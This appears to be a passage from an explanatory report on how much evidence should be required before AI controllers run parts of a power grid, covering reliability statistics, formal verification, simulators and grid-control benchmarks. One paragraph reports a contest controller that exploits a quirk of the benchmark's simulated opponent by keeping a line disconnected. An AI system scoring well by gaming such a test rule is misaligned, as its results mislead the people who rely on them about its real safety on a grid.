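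Together, these premises make a good case for a strict burden on a controller that could black out a region. The case is much weaker for a forecast on one feeder, where the harm is small and local. The premise about averages is also a problem for the strict view. If ordinary operating data cannot show that disasters are rare enough, an operator may never meet the burden, and "barred until shown safe" may become a permanent ban.

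### The standard that people and existing equipment meet

Human operators fall far short of the higher safety integrity levels (SILs). HSE's guidance on control systems for hazardous plants assumes that when operators need to act, they typically fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a company may claim a failure rate of one in a hundred. A rule that AI must meet SIL 4 before taking over such a task would therefore require it to fail at most one-thousandth as often as a typical operator. Many automatic controls already on the grid never had to meet such a standard either.

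This is a strong objection to demanding near-perfection, but a fair comparison has to include every way the AI can fail. HSE's figure covers a person who misses an alarm. An AI controller can also cause the emergency, as well as miss the alarm. Two copies of a model may well make the same mistake in the same minute, which two operators in different control rooms will seldom do.

Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the human baseline is hard to establish even for cars. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new self-driving car may also look safer than the average car because it has automatic emergency braking, even if its computer drives worse than a person would in the same car. A utility could make a similar mistake if it installed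 new voltage sensors together with its AI controller and credited the controller with all of the improvement. It should compare the controller with the old rules using the same sensors.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

A strict burden of proof can also cause deaths by delaying something that would have prevented them. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, tries to estimate how many by comparing a policy of allowing self-driving cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

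*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars. The user supplies assumptions about how quickly people switch to self-driving cars, how fast those cars improve, how much they change the amount of driving, and how much safer ordinary cars become. Kalra and Groves note that the model does not predict any of these inputs.

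Kalra and Groves ran the model for 500 possible futures. In none of them did waiting reduce deaths in the long term, and in some it cost more than half a million lives. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) works through one pair of scenarios:

- Cars go on sale in 2020 when they are 10% safer than human drivers. By 2035 they are about 90% safer, and after 40 years they account for 80% of miles driven. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070.
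- Cars go on sale in 2040, when they are almost perfect. People adopt them faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years. They save 580,000 lives by 2070.

Early introduction does better partly because it starts saving lives 20 years sooner and gives the cars more miles to learn from. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, when the report came out. RAND states that neither he nor his employers influenced it.

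The RAND report compares how safe the cars must be, but not how sure regulators must be that they are that safe. Each policy assumes that somebody can tell when a car has become 10% or 90% safer, and RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to do so. Koopman and Widen explain that the cars had driven too few miles to measure their death rate. About one person dies for every 74 million miles driven in the United States, and robotaxi companies were claiming perhaps one to three million miles each when they wrote. Waymo has since passed 100 million miles, but at the average US rate that distance would involve only one or two deaths. A car that regulators believe to be 10% safer could really be 20% more dangerous, and letting it on the road early would then cause more deaths.

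Kalra thought the right threshold was "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She did not recommend the lowest threshold because a backlash after a crash could halt the industry.

### From cars to the grid

Human drivers were involved in more than 37,000 deaths on US roads in 2016, so each year without safer cars was certain to do great harm. On the feeder, waiting mostly costs money. If the controller lets each of the 20 homes export an extra 6 kilowatt-hours a day, the street exports 43,800 more a year, worth about $2,200 at 5 cents each. Delay would do more harm where a model could prevent outages, since a long power cut in a heatwave can kill people.

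The bigger difference is that grid failures are correlated. RAND's model adds up deaths over miles driven, so doubling the miles at the same death rate doubles the deaths. Harm on a grid can jump once the lost power exceeds the reserves. Suppose a grid keeps 3,000 megawatts in reserve. If a faulty update cuts off exports on 1,000 feeders, the grid loses 80 megawatts, which the reserve easily covers. If the same update reaches 40,000 feeders, the grid loses 3,200 megawatts and may black out.

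Going from 1,000 to 40,000 feeders raises the benefit from about $2.2 million a year to $88 million. But if each blackout would cost $10 billion, the controllers do more harm than good when blackouts happen more often than about once every 114 years. A pilot lasting a few months cannot show whether a failure happens every 20 years or every 1,000.

Koopman and Widen raise the same objection for cars. Putting one computer driver in every vehicle lets the whole fleet learn, but one fault or disruption can then affect hundreds of cars at once. One of their examples was a large power cut that affects traffic signals. Such a power cut stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco the following year.

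The learning argument is also weaker on a grid. Cars provide data from varied roads and weather, whereas 40,000 feeders in one region mostly share the same weather. A utility could learn much of what it needs from a few hundred feeders chosen for their variety, and the reserve would easily cover a failure common to all of them. The harm from delay is therefore a good reason to start early on a small scale, but not to install the controller everywhere early.

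### A burden that rises with the stakes

A graded burden of proof requires more evidence when the worst plausible consequence is more severe, the model has more authority, or its actions are harder to reverse. A single rule for every model would be too strict for a forecast or too lax for a controller on 40,000 feeders. British practice is already partly graded, since HSE expects operators to bear higher costs when the risk is higher. Dai and colleagues argue that greater autonomy needs more explicit constraints. They measure autonomy partly by which actions a system may take, how quickly it acts, and how people can override it.

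The assessment of consequences has to cover every copy of the model, because if a utility applied for permission one feeder at a time, each application would look harmless. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (Papalia, Dawson et al., 2025) describes tools that coordinate home solar panels and batteries in real time as promising but not yet validated at scale.

Irreversibility depends on how much harm an action does before somebody can undo it. The utility can replace a bad export limit after five minutes, but it cannot repair an overheated transformer or restart a blacked-out region that quickly. A bad forecast is easier to correct if somebody notices it before acting on it.

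Applied to the solar feeder, a graded burden might look like this:

| Degree of authority | Default | What the utility must show |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Allowed unless shown to be unreliable | Errors no worse than the present method's, including on sunny days with low demand |
| Recommends | Allowed on trial | The above, and that operators have the time and information to reject a bad limit |
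| Acts after approval | Barred until shown safe | That approval stops enough of the unsafe limits |
| Acts alone within fixed limits | Barred until shown safe | That no permitted command endangers the street, or the wider grid if every copy sends it at once, and that the fallback works |
| Acts without such limits | Barred until shown safe | That the model itself sends dangerous commands rarely enough, counting all copies |

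Operator approval alone may not be enough. If a controller sets about ten unsafe limits a year on each feeder and the operator misses one in ten, each feeder would still get an unsafe limit about once a year. With HSE's best figure for operators, that falls to about once in ten years.

When the model acts alone within fixed limits, the utility can meet much of the burden of proof by showing that the limits are safe, rather than the model. A ceiling of 10 kilowatts per home is too high for this feeder, but a ceiling of 4 kilowatts would keep the voltage within the band whatever the neural network did, provided the near end stayed at nominal voltage. The utility would then need evidence about its cable and transformer, which it can measure. But the old fixed limit already allowed 5 kilowatts, so the controller would be worth having only if the utility could justify a higher ceiling. The utility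 would also need to limit how many feeders could cut their exports at once.

Without fixed limits, the utility would have to show that the model itself makes fewer than one dangerous decision in 1.2 million to reach SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, on one feeder. It would have little reason to try, because few homes have enough panels to export more than 10 kilowatts.

A lower burden of proof for advisory systems gives companies a reason to describe their systems as advisory. Regulators can guard against this by checking how often operators reject recommendations and how long they spend on each one. If an operator confirms all 288 limits a day without looking at them, the controller is in effect acting alone, and the utility should have to meet the burden of proof for an autonomous system.

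## What testing and mathematical proof can show about rare failures

The most direct evidence that a controller rarely fails is a long record without failures, but such a record supports a much weaker claim than most people expect. To support a stronger claim, engineers can sometimes prove that a neural network's output stays within a bound for every input in a given range, though such a proof also has gaps.

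### The rule of three

Suppose the feeder controller causes overvoltages at random, at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance that it causes none in T years is e^(−λT). The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, so a clean record is evidence against high rates. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / T ≈ 3/T

A controller with a failure rate above 3/T would have had less than a 5% chance of running for time T without a failure, so 3/T is the 95% upper bound on the rate. This shortcut is called the rule of three.

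Six months without an overvoltage on one feeder give a bound of 3/0.5, so they support only the claim "fewer than six overvoltages a year". To support "fewer than one in ten years", the utility needs thirty years without an overvoltage. If one occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/T, where T is the number of years observed, and the utility needs 47 years in total.

The controller also has to be much better than claimed to be likely to pass such a test. One that causes an overvoltage once every ten years on average has only a 5% chance of going thirty years without one. To have an even chance of passing, it would have to cause one no more than about once every 43 years.

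Thirty years is too long to wait to approve a controller, but a utility can collect thirty feeder-years of data in 110 days by running it on 100 feeders at once.

| Claim about each feeder | Clean time on one feeder | Clean time on 100 feeders, if failures are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 overvoltages a year | 6 months | 2 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 10 years | 30 years | 110 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 125 days |
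| Fewer than 1 in 100 million hours | 34,000 years | 340 years |

The last two rows correspond to the loosest limits for safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 4.

The figures in the right-hand column are valid only if failures on different feeders are independent and the trial includes the same mix of conditions as years of operation. Neither is likely to be true of 100 copies of one model on neighbouring streets. A trial from May to August contains one summer and no winter, however many feeders take part. If every copy would fail on the same mild public holiday, 110 days on 100 feeders provide no more evidence than 110 days on one, and the bound is ten overvoltages a year instead of one in ten years. The correct bound is probably between these two, and the trial data alone may not show where. The pooled figure is also an average, so one street with an unusually long cable could have a much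 higher failure rate.

By the same arithmetic, a robotaxi company's cars would need to drive about 222 million miles without a death to show that they are no more deadly than the US average of one death per 74 million miles. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a car which drives a million miles safely probably fails less than once in a million miles. This inference is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. The paper adds that the inference breaks down if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

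### Why testing cannot reach very low rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a computer fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testing one computer until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 at once until one failed would take 114 years.

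Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from a different kind of statistics. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run without failure for a time t₀. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After six clean months, the chance of another six is therefore one half, and the chance of another ten years is below 5%.

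Fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

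Engineers have tried to get around this limit by having separate teams write versions of the same program, then using the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli show that checking whether the failures are independent takes as long as testing the whole system. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would probably not reveal any joint failures. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two neural networks trained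 on the same feeder's records may well have more in common than two programs written by different teams.

Butler and Finelli calculate that testing can show very low failure rates if a program makes few decisions and engineers can test each one much faster than real time. The feeder controller makes only 12 decisions an hour. To show fewer than one dangerous decision in 1.2 million, the loosest SIL 1 limit, the utility needs 3.6 million correct test decisions. At a tenth of a second each, these take 100 hours on a computer, compared with 34 years on the feeder itself. But the test inputs must occur in the same proportions as in real use, and the utility needs a trustworthy model of how the feeder's voltage responds to tell whether each decision was safe.

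Sources disagree somewhat about how far to take this pessimism. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some meaningful cases, and that merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible for the feeder, because a target of one failure in ten years is far easier to test than one in 100 million hours.

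Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design systems so that no program needs to be that reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance of the time, under which an operator could never assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability required.

### Counting evidence from before the trial

The rule of three uses only the clean record as evidence. A utility usually knows more, for example that the supplier's earlier controllers worked well or that engineers have checked the code. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with the record, but it requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend the probabilities they chose.

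Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from experts. They state one claim and their confidence in it, and the method assumes the worst case consistent with that statement. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an early paper behind the method, starts from the premise that claims about safety are rarely certain and will continue to depend on expert judgement.

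Say the utility's engineers are 90% confident before the trial that the controller causes at most one overvoltage in 100 years. They want to be 95% confident of a weaker claim, that it causes at most one in ten years. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of belief sits just above one in ten years, where a clean record does least to rule it out, and the 90% sits at exactly one in 100 years. After T clean years, the odds in favour of the weaker claim are

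(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((0.1 − 0.01)T)

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The controller reaches those odds after 8.3 failure-free feeder-years instead of 30. If the engineers start with 80% confidence, they need 17 feeder-years. If they start with 50%, they need 33, so the method saves no testing time.

Much therefore depends on whether the engineers' 90% confidence is justified. Littlewood and Strigini say that if a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, an observer with no other information should give the next project an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. Reaching 90% would take eight similar projects, all known to have met their reliability target. For very low failure rates, such confidence shortens testing too little to matter. Even with 90% confidence in a rate ten times better than the target, showing fewer than one failure in 100 million hours would still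 take about 9,500 years of testing without a failure.

### What a software update does to the record

If a supplier updates the controller after thirty clean feeder-years, that record applies only to the old version. An update that fixes one fault may introduce a worse one, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. They report that in some large programs, a fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

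Retraining a neural network can be harder to assess than an ordinary fix because it may change every parameter at once. A controller retrained on data from a cloudy spring may behave differently on a hot holiday, even though nobody intended that change. In the cooling trials by Luo and colleagues, each version ran the plant for about a day. A day without failures would support only the claim that a version fails fewer than about 1,100 times a year. A utility that updates its controller every month can never use data from one feeder to show a rate below 36 failures a year.

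The old version's record is still some evidence about the new version if the two are closely similar, and it could justify some of the starting confidence in a conservative Bayesian calculation. But Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, so the utility would have to argue for the similarity case by case.

### Proving a bound for every input

Testing checks a neural network at chosen inputs. *Formal verification* proves a statement about every input in a region, including those nobody has tried. The region might contain every combination of demand and sunshine within stated limits.

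A network with two artificial neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Let x be the demand on the street, scaled from 0 to 1, and let the network set an export limit of

L(x) = 3.5 + ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

kilowatts per home. ReLU is a function common in neural networks that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The utility wants a proof that L never exceeds 4 kilowatts, the limit at which the far end of the example feeder reaches the top of its voltage band.

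A quick way to bound L is to bound each part separately. The first ReLU is at most 1 and the other is at least 0, so L is at most 3.5 + 1 − 0 = 4.5. This bound is correct but too loose to help, because the first ReLU reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the other is then 0.5, not 0.

Splitting the region at x = 0.5 solves the problem. In the lower half, both ReLUs output zero and L is 3.5. In the upper half, both pass their inputs through, so L = 3.5 + (2x − 1) − (x − 0.5) = 3 + x, which is at most 4. The two halves cover every possible x, so this proves that L never exceeds 4. Testing the network at a thousand values of x would not have checked the values between them.

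The attempt failed even though there is no demand at which the network sets a limit of 4.5 kilowatts. A proved bound can be far worse than anything the network would actually do, and much of the work in this field aims to tighten such bounds.

Software can do the same for larger networks. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading program of this kind. The program encloses each curve or bend in the network between straight lines and carries these lines through to get a guaranteed bound on the output. If the bound is too loose, it splits the region and tries again, processing tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It then reports the claim as verified, false or unknown.

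The controller may also need a proof about its behaviour over time. Each export limit on the feeder could be acceptable by itself while a series of them makes the voltage swing up and down. Engineers can rule this out with a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the system. The number is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. Li and colleagues train a second neural network as this function and verify that the number falls from every state in the region except those very close to the desired state.

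### Verified networks for power-flow calculations

Electricity researchers have applied these methods to AC optimal power flow, the calculation of the cheapest generator settings that keep voltages and line flows within limits. This calculation is slow on a large grid. A neural network can approximate the answer thousands of times faster, but the settings it produces may break a limit.

In 2020, Venzke, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues published worst-case guarantees for such networks. They turned each network into an optimisation problem whose solution is the largest violation the network can produce. The method is exact but scales badly. *Performance Verification of Machine Learning Models*, a University of Vermont grant proposal from about 2024, reports that after researchers extended the method to the full AC equations, small problems on a grid with 39 buses (points where lines, generators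 or customers connect) could take up to five hours. According to the proposal, verifiers could handle image and other networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, but no study of power grids had gone beyond about 1,000 buses. It also reports no known use of verification methods by the power industry.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) verified small neural networks, with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons, for grids of 57 to 793 buses. They trained some in the usual way and others with an extra penalty for the worst violation that a verifier could not rule out. They compared the worst violation in 5,000 test cases with the proved bound on violations for every demand pattern in the region.

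The table covers networks that predict the voltage at every bus. Each figure shows how far a voltage could go beyond its limit, as a multiple of the nominal voltage.

| Grid | Training | Worst in 5,000 tests | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | Usual | 0.00 | 3.44 |
| 57 buses | With penalty | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 793 buses | Usual | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| 793 buses | With penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

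The true worst case lies between the last two columns, since a test finds a violation that can happen and a proof rules out any violation above its bound. For the normally trained network on 793 buses, that range is 0.01 to 53, too wide to be useful to an operator. The high figure probably reflects loose bounds more than real behaviour, and the researchers stopped each search after 100 or 300 seconds. The penalty narrowed the range a great deal, but Giraud and colleagues accept that a possible violation of 0.35, or 80 volts on a 230-volt supply, may be too high for widespread use. They did prove that one of the networks for the 57-bus grid never overloads a line.

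That proof covers demand between 60 and 100% of nominal at each bus, so it does not apply on a quiet holiday when demand falls to 55%. It also assumes a fixed grid layout. The Vermont proposal notes that existing verifiers could not model lines switching in and out, which is a serious gap for operators who must meet the N-1 rule.

A further difficulty is that proving a network's predicted voltages stay within limits does not guarantee that the real voltages will. On the 793-bus grid, the demand implied by the predicted voltages matched the real demand at individual buses by only about 85% with the penalty, compared with about 90% without it.

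### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend proof from a network's outputs to their effects on the world. They call their approach *guaranteed safe AI*, and it has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in mathematical terms;
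- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the solar feeder, the world model would contain the cable, the transformer, the solar panels and the range of household demand. The specification would require the voltage to stay within its band at every house. The verifier would have to show that no export limit the controller can choose breaks this requirement under any conditions in the model. The model could allow each home to draw anything from 0 to 10 kilowatts at any moment. The proof would then have to hold for every combination of household demand, so the verifier would not need to predict what each household does.

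Dalrymple and colleagues think that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to provide this kind of guarantee, because tests can miss serious faults. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better structural theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

### A proof is only as good as its model

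The main objection is that a proof applies to a mathematical description, which may be wrong, for example if the utility's records list the wrong cable. Littlewood and Strigini considered this a more fundamental problem than mistakes in proofs, which they expected better techniques to reduce.

The specification can also be wrong. If it only sets voltage requirements for each street, a controller could be proven to meet it and still black out the wider grid by cutting exports on 40,000 feeders at once.

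Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the utility isn't sure of the cable's resistance, it can ask for a proof that covers every value from 0.1 to 0.14 ohms. This lowers the export limit from 4 kilowatts per home to about 2.9. The utility can recover the difference by measuring the cable, which is much easier than finding out how a neural network behaves in all conditions.

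The chance that a proof's model of the real world is wrong is harder to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, so a proof for n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The feeder controller makes 105,120 decisions a year. For the proof to hold for a year with 95% probability, the model may be wrong at no more than about one step in two million. Under the rule of three, showing this by comparing the model with the street would take about 58 feeder-years without an error, so rare failures are still hard to rule out by testing, but in the model rather than the controller.

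They also reply that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down. This is a good reason to prefer a stated model to an unstated one. But a live trial doesn't depend on a model of the cable the way a proof does, because it uses the real cable, even if nobody knows its resistance. The trial covers only the few real conditions that happen to occur, whereas a proof covers every condition in the model. The utility needs the trial mainly to check the model, which takes far less time than waiting for rare failures if the model's errors show up in ordinary voltage readings.

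### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025), David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argued for applying them to power grids. He argued that tests might cover equipment failures in many kinds of weather and still miss a transformer that overheats in a heatwave just as clouds cut solar output. An AI system would therefore have to supply a proof that its actions keep the grid within safe bounds, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone deployed the system. Operators would then keep checking that the real grid still matched the mathematical model used in the proof.

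Nine research teams joined the programme's applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The programme has since moved away from physical infrastructure. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that the agency had stopped a funding round for specialised machine learning because general AI models had improved faster than expected. Dalrymple now expected those models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs.

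ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems, though existing projects will finish. Its page lists eight new projects, all in cybersecurity, which share £22 million. Formal proof has a better record in cybersecurity than in neural control. In an earlier American programme, formally proven software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers, including on a helicopter with a crew.

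Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. AI agents would produce proofs far faster than people can, and people would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, which are most of what would still have to be taken on trust. Ammann warns in *Safeguarded AI* that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. She considers learned certificates, such as the Lyapunov functions described above, a promising alternative, because a small trusted program can check a certificate with far less computation than an AI system needs to find one. Balancing energy grids remains on the programme's list of possible uses. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has yet to decide whether to open another call for applications before then.

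## Evidence from simulators, digital twins and test beds

A proof about the solar feeder depends on a mathematical model of the cable, and a trial on the street may run for years before a rare event occurs. Engineers can cause such an event in a simulator or on a test bed, where an overvoltage harms nobody. The result applies to the street only as far as the simulator or test bed resembles it.

### From recorded data to a full-scale test bed

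| Setting | On the solar feeder | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Last summer's readings, replayed | Forecast errors, and the limits the controller would have set | How the voltage would have responded to those limits |
| Simulator | A computer model of a typical feeder | Responses to rare or dangerous conditions | Effects that its builders left out or got wrong |
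| Digital twin | A model of this street, kept up to date from its meters | Effects of this street's own cable, homes and panels | Errors in the meters that supply its data |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real controller and inverters, wired to a simulated street | Late messages, timing faults, oddities of particular inverters | Errors in the simulated street |
| Full-scale test bed | Real cable, transformer and inverters on a closed site | Physical effects that nobody modelled | Years of wear, residents' behaviour, thousands of feeders at once |

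Because simulation is so much faster than real time, engineers try thousands of cases in it and take a few of them to hardware.

Sandia National Laboratories' *As data-center demand grows, Sandia advances AI controls to keep voltage steady* describes a controller tested in several of these settings. The team built it in simulation, then connected it to commercial inverters and a simulated grid in a laboratory, and then ran it at two sites in Lubbock, Texas. Rachid Darbali-Zamora, an engineer on the project, said simulations don't really capture communication problems. In the laboratory, the team could check whether the controller still performed well when messages arrived late.

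The field evidence is weaker. The controller brought a voltage that usually runs about 5% high closer to its target, but the team compared only one day with the controller to one day without it. Two days are too few to separate the controller's effect from a change in weather or demand, let alone to show how often it fails.

Nuclear engineers have a strong reason to test away from the real plant. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grand Challenges* lists a non-nuclear test bed for very small reactors and a digital twin of the AGN-201 reactor, and describes the twin as the first of its kind. The laboratory is building on both as it works towards nearly autonomous reactors.

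Even the largest test beds are small compared with a grid. *Data Center Power Systems* (Wallen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes equipment at the National Laboratory of the Rockies that can imitate grid disturbances for machines of up to about 20 megawatts, enough for 250 streets exporting 80 kilowatts each. A utility would have to return to simulation to study 40,000 feeders.

### How engineers validate a simulator

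Engineers distinguish four checks on a simulator, listed in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026). For the feeder, conceptual-model validity means that the simulator's assumptions suit the purpose, and model verification means checking that the code carries out those assumptions correctly. Operational validity means that the simulated voltages match measured ones closely enough, and data validity means that the cable records and meter readings are right.

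Comparing simulated and measured voltages is the most direct check, but it may miss an error if too little power is flowing during the test. Suppose the records give a resistance of 0.1 ohms, the true value is 0.14 ohms, and the meter is accurate to 0.5%, or about 1.15 volts. On a cloudy day, when the street exports 16 kilowatts, the error shifts the far-end voltage by only 0.9 volts, which the meter cannot reliably detect. On a sunny day, when the street exports 80 kilowatts, the shift is 4.6 volts, which the meter can easily detect. A simulator could therefore pass validation in November and still predict the wrong voltages in June.

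The simulator could also be right at every export level on record and wrong just above the highest one. Suppose the real inverters trip at 253 volts and the simulator leaves this out. Under the old limit of 5 kilowatts per home, the voltage at the far end never goes above about 244 volts if the near end stays at nominal, so the simulator matches every reading. At 8 kilowatts, the far end reaches 253 volts, and the real inverters start to trip while the simulated ones keep running. Models of real grids have had similar gaps, which engineers discovered only after a disturbance.

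The utility should therefore state the range of exports, demand and supply voltage over which it has compared the simulator with measurements from the street, because results outside that range are unchecked predictions.

### The Learning to Run a Power Network contests

Researchers often compare grid controllers on benchmarks, which give every controller the same simulated grid and scoring rule. The best known come from Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of contests built on software from RTE, the French transmission operator. Every five simulated minutes, a controller may switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change generator output. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects, and the scenario ends early if any customers lose supply.

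*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the first contest, in 2019, used a grid with 20 lines and five generators. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a much harder contest in 2020, which attracted over 300 participants. In one part, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, and in the other, the share of renewable energy differed from that in the training data.

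Each controller faced 24 week-long scenarios. An immediate blackout scored −100, doing nothing scored 0, completing the scenario scored 80, and lower operating costs earned up to 20 more. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both parts, with average scores of 59.26 and 51.06. The organisers' own rule-based system scored about 25 in the part with the opponent.

These scores show that learned controllers could beat a simple set of rules, but the contest was easier than real operation in two ways. The organisers drew the final scenarios from the same statistical distribution as those competitors had used to check their progress. Controllers could also simulate an action before taking it, and all of the top ten in each part did so. They could plan with a model of the same grid they were tested on, whereas a real operator's model always differs somewhat from the actual grid.

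In the 2026 contest, a controller with no learned decision rule completed 189 of 208 final scenarios on a 118-bus grid. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the controller, which combines conventional optimisation with short simulations of each promising action. Part of its method works only inside the benchmark. The simulated opponent has a list of lines it can attack in each region and cancels an attack if any line on the list is already out of service, so the controller keeps one line in each region disconnected.

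Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on the contest's rule. On a real grid, opening one line would not stop a storm from hitting the others, and it would leave the grid with less spare capacity when the storm arrived.

### RL2Grid and PFΔ

*RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned the L2RPN software into a standard set of tasks with advice from grid operators. The main measure is the share of a simulated month for which a controller keeps the grid from collapsing. On a grid with 14 substations, the best of the common learning methods averaged 99%, helped by a rule that kept it from acting while no line was close to its limit. On three versions of larger grids, with 36 or 118 substations, the best averages were 19% to 29%, or roughly six to nine days.

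Each training run lasted at most 48 hours, so longer training might have produced better results. A more worrying result is that one controller penalised for overloading lines overloaded them more severely than controllers without the penalty, perhaps because the penalty made the task too hard for it to learn to run the grid at all.

A different method has since scored about as well on a 14-substation grid. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) adapted AlphaZero, known for playing board games, into a controller that kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of a simulated four weeks. Like the best method in RL2Grid, it acted only when a line came close to its limit. A controller that never acted averaged 10.5%. But any average below 100% means that some runs ended in collapse. If those runs failed halfway through on average, about one in 32 failed, which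 no grid operator would accept.

High scores on one grid may not carry over to another. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) describes a leading controller for the 118-bus grid, adapted from a 2023 contest winner, as highly specialised and tailored to one set of actions. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator uses synthetic data, that real grids may have thousands of buses, and that the N-1 rule requires checking the loss of every component, which a random opponent does not do.

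*PFΔ* (Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues, 2025) tests a narrower task, calculating voltages and power flows from known demand and generation. It contains 859,800 solved cases on grids of 14 to 2,000 buses, including cases with one or two components missing and cases close to voltage collapse. Neural networks trained only on the intact grid generally did poorly once a component was missing. Training on cases with one missing component also improved their results on cases with two. All three types of neural network performed poorly on grids of a different size from those used in training.

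The fastest neural network was about five times as fast as a standard solver, partly because it ran on a graphics processor, but none of the networks matched the solver's precision. Starting from a crude initial guess, the solver found an answer in 95.2% of cases with 57 buses, 43.4% with 500 and none with 2,000, although every case had a solution. A solver's failure to find an answer doesn't prove that the real grid would collapse, so a test report should count such cases separately from blackouts.

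### How studies of AI protection overstate performance

AI models for protective relays often achieve almost perfect scores in published studies. An earlier review of 119 studies, which shares some authors with the protection framework, found that only 16% used real-world data and 1.7% released their code or models. Oelhaf and colleagues argue that a score means little unless the study describes the task, the available information and the testing method. For example, 99% accuracy on a simple line may be less impressive than 90% on a complicated network.

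One study used 9,022 simulated faults on one type of 90-kilovolt double line. A small neural network identified the type of fault with a score of 0.991 out of 1, where rare and common types count equally. Its average error in locating the fault was 10.2% of the line's length, or about 5 kilometres on a 50-kilometre line.

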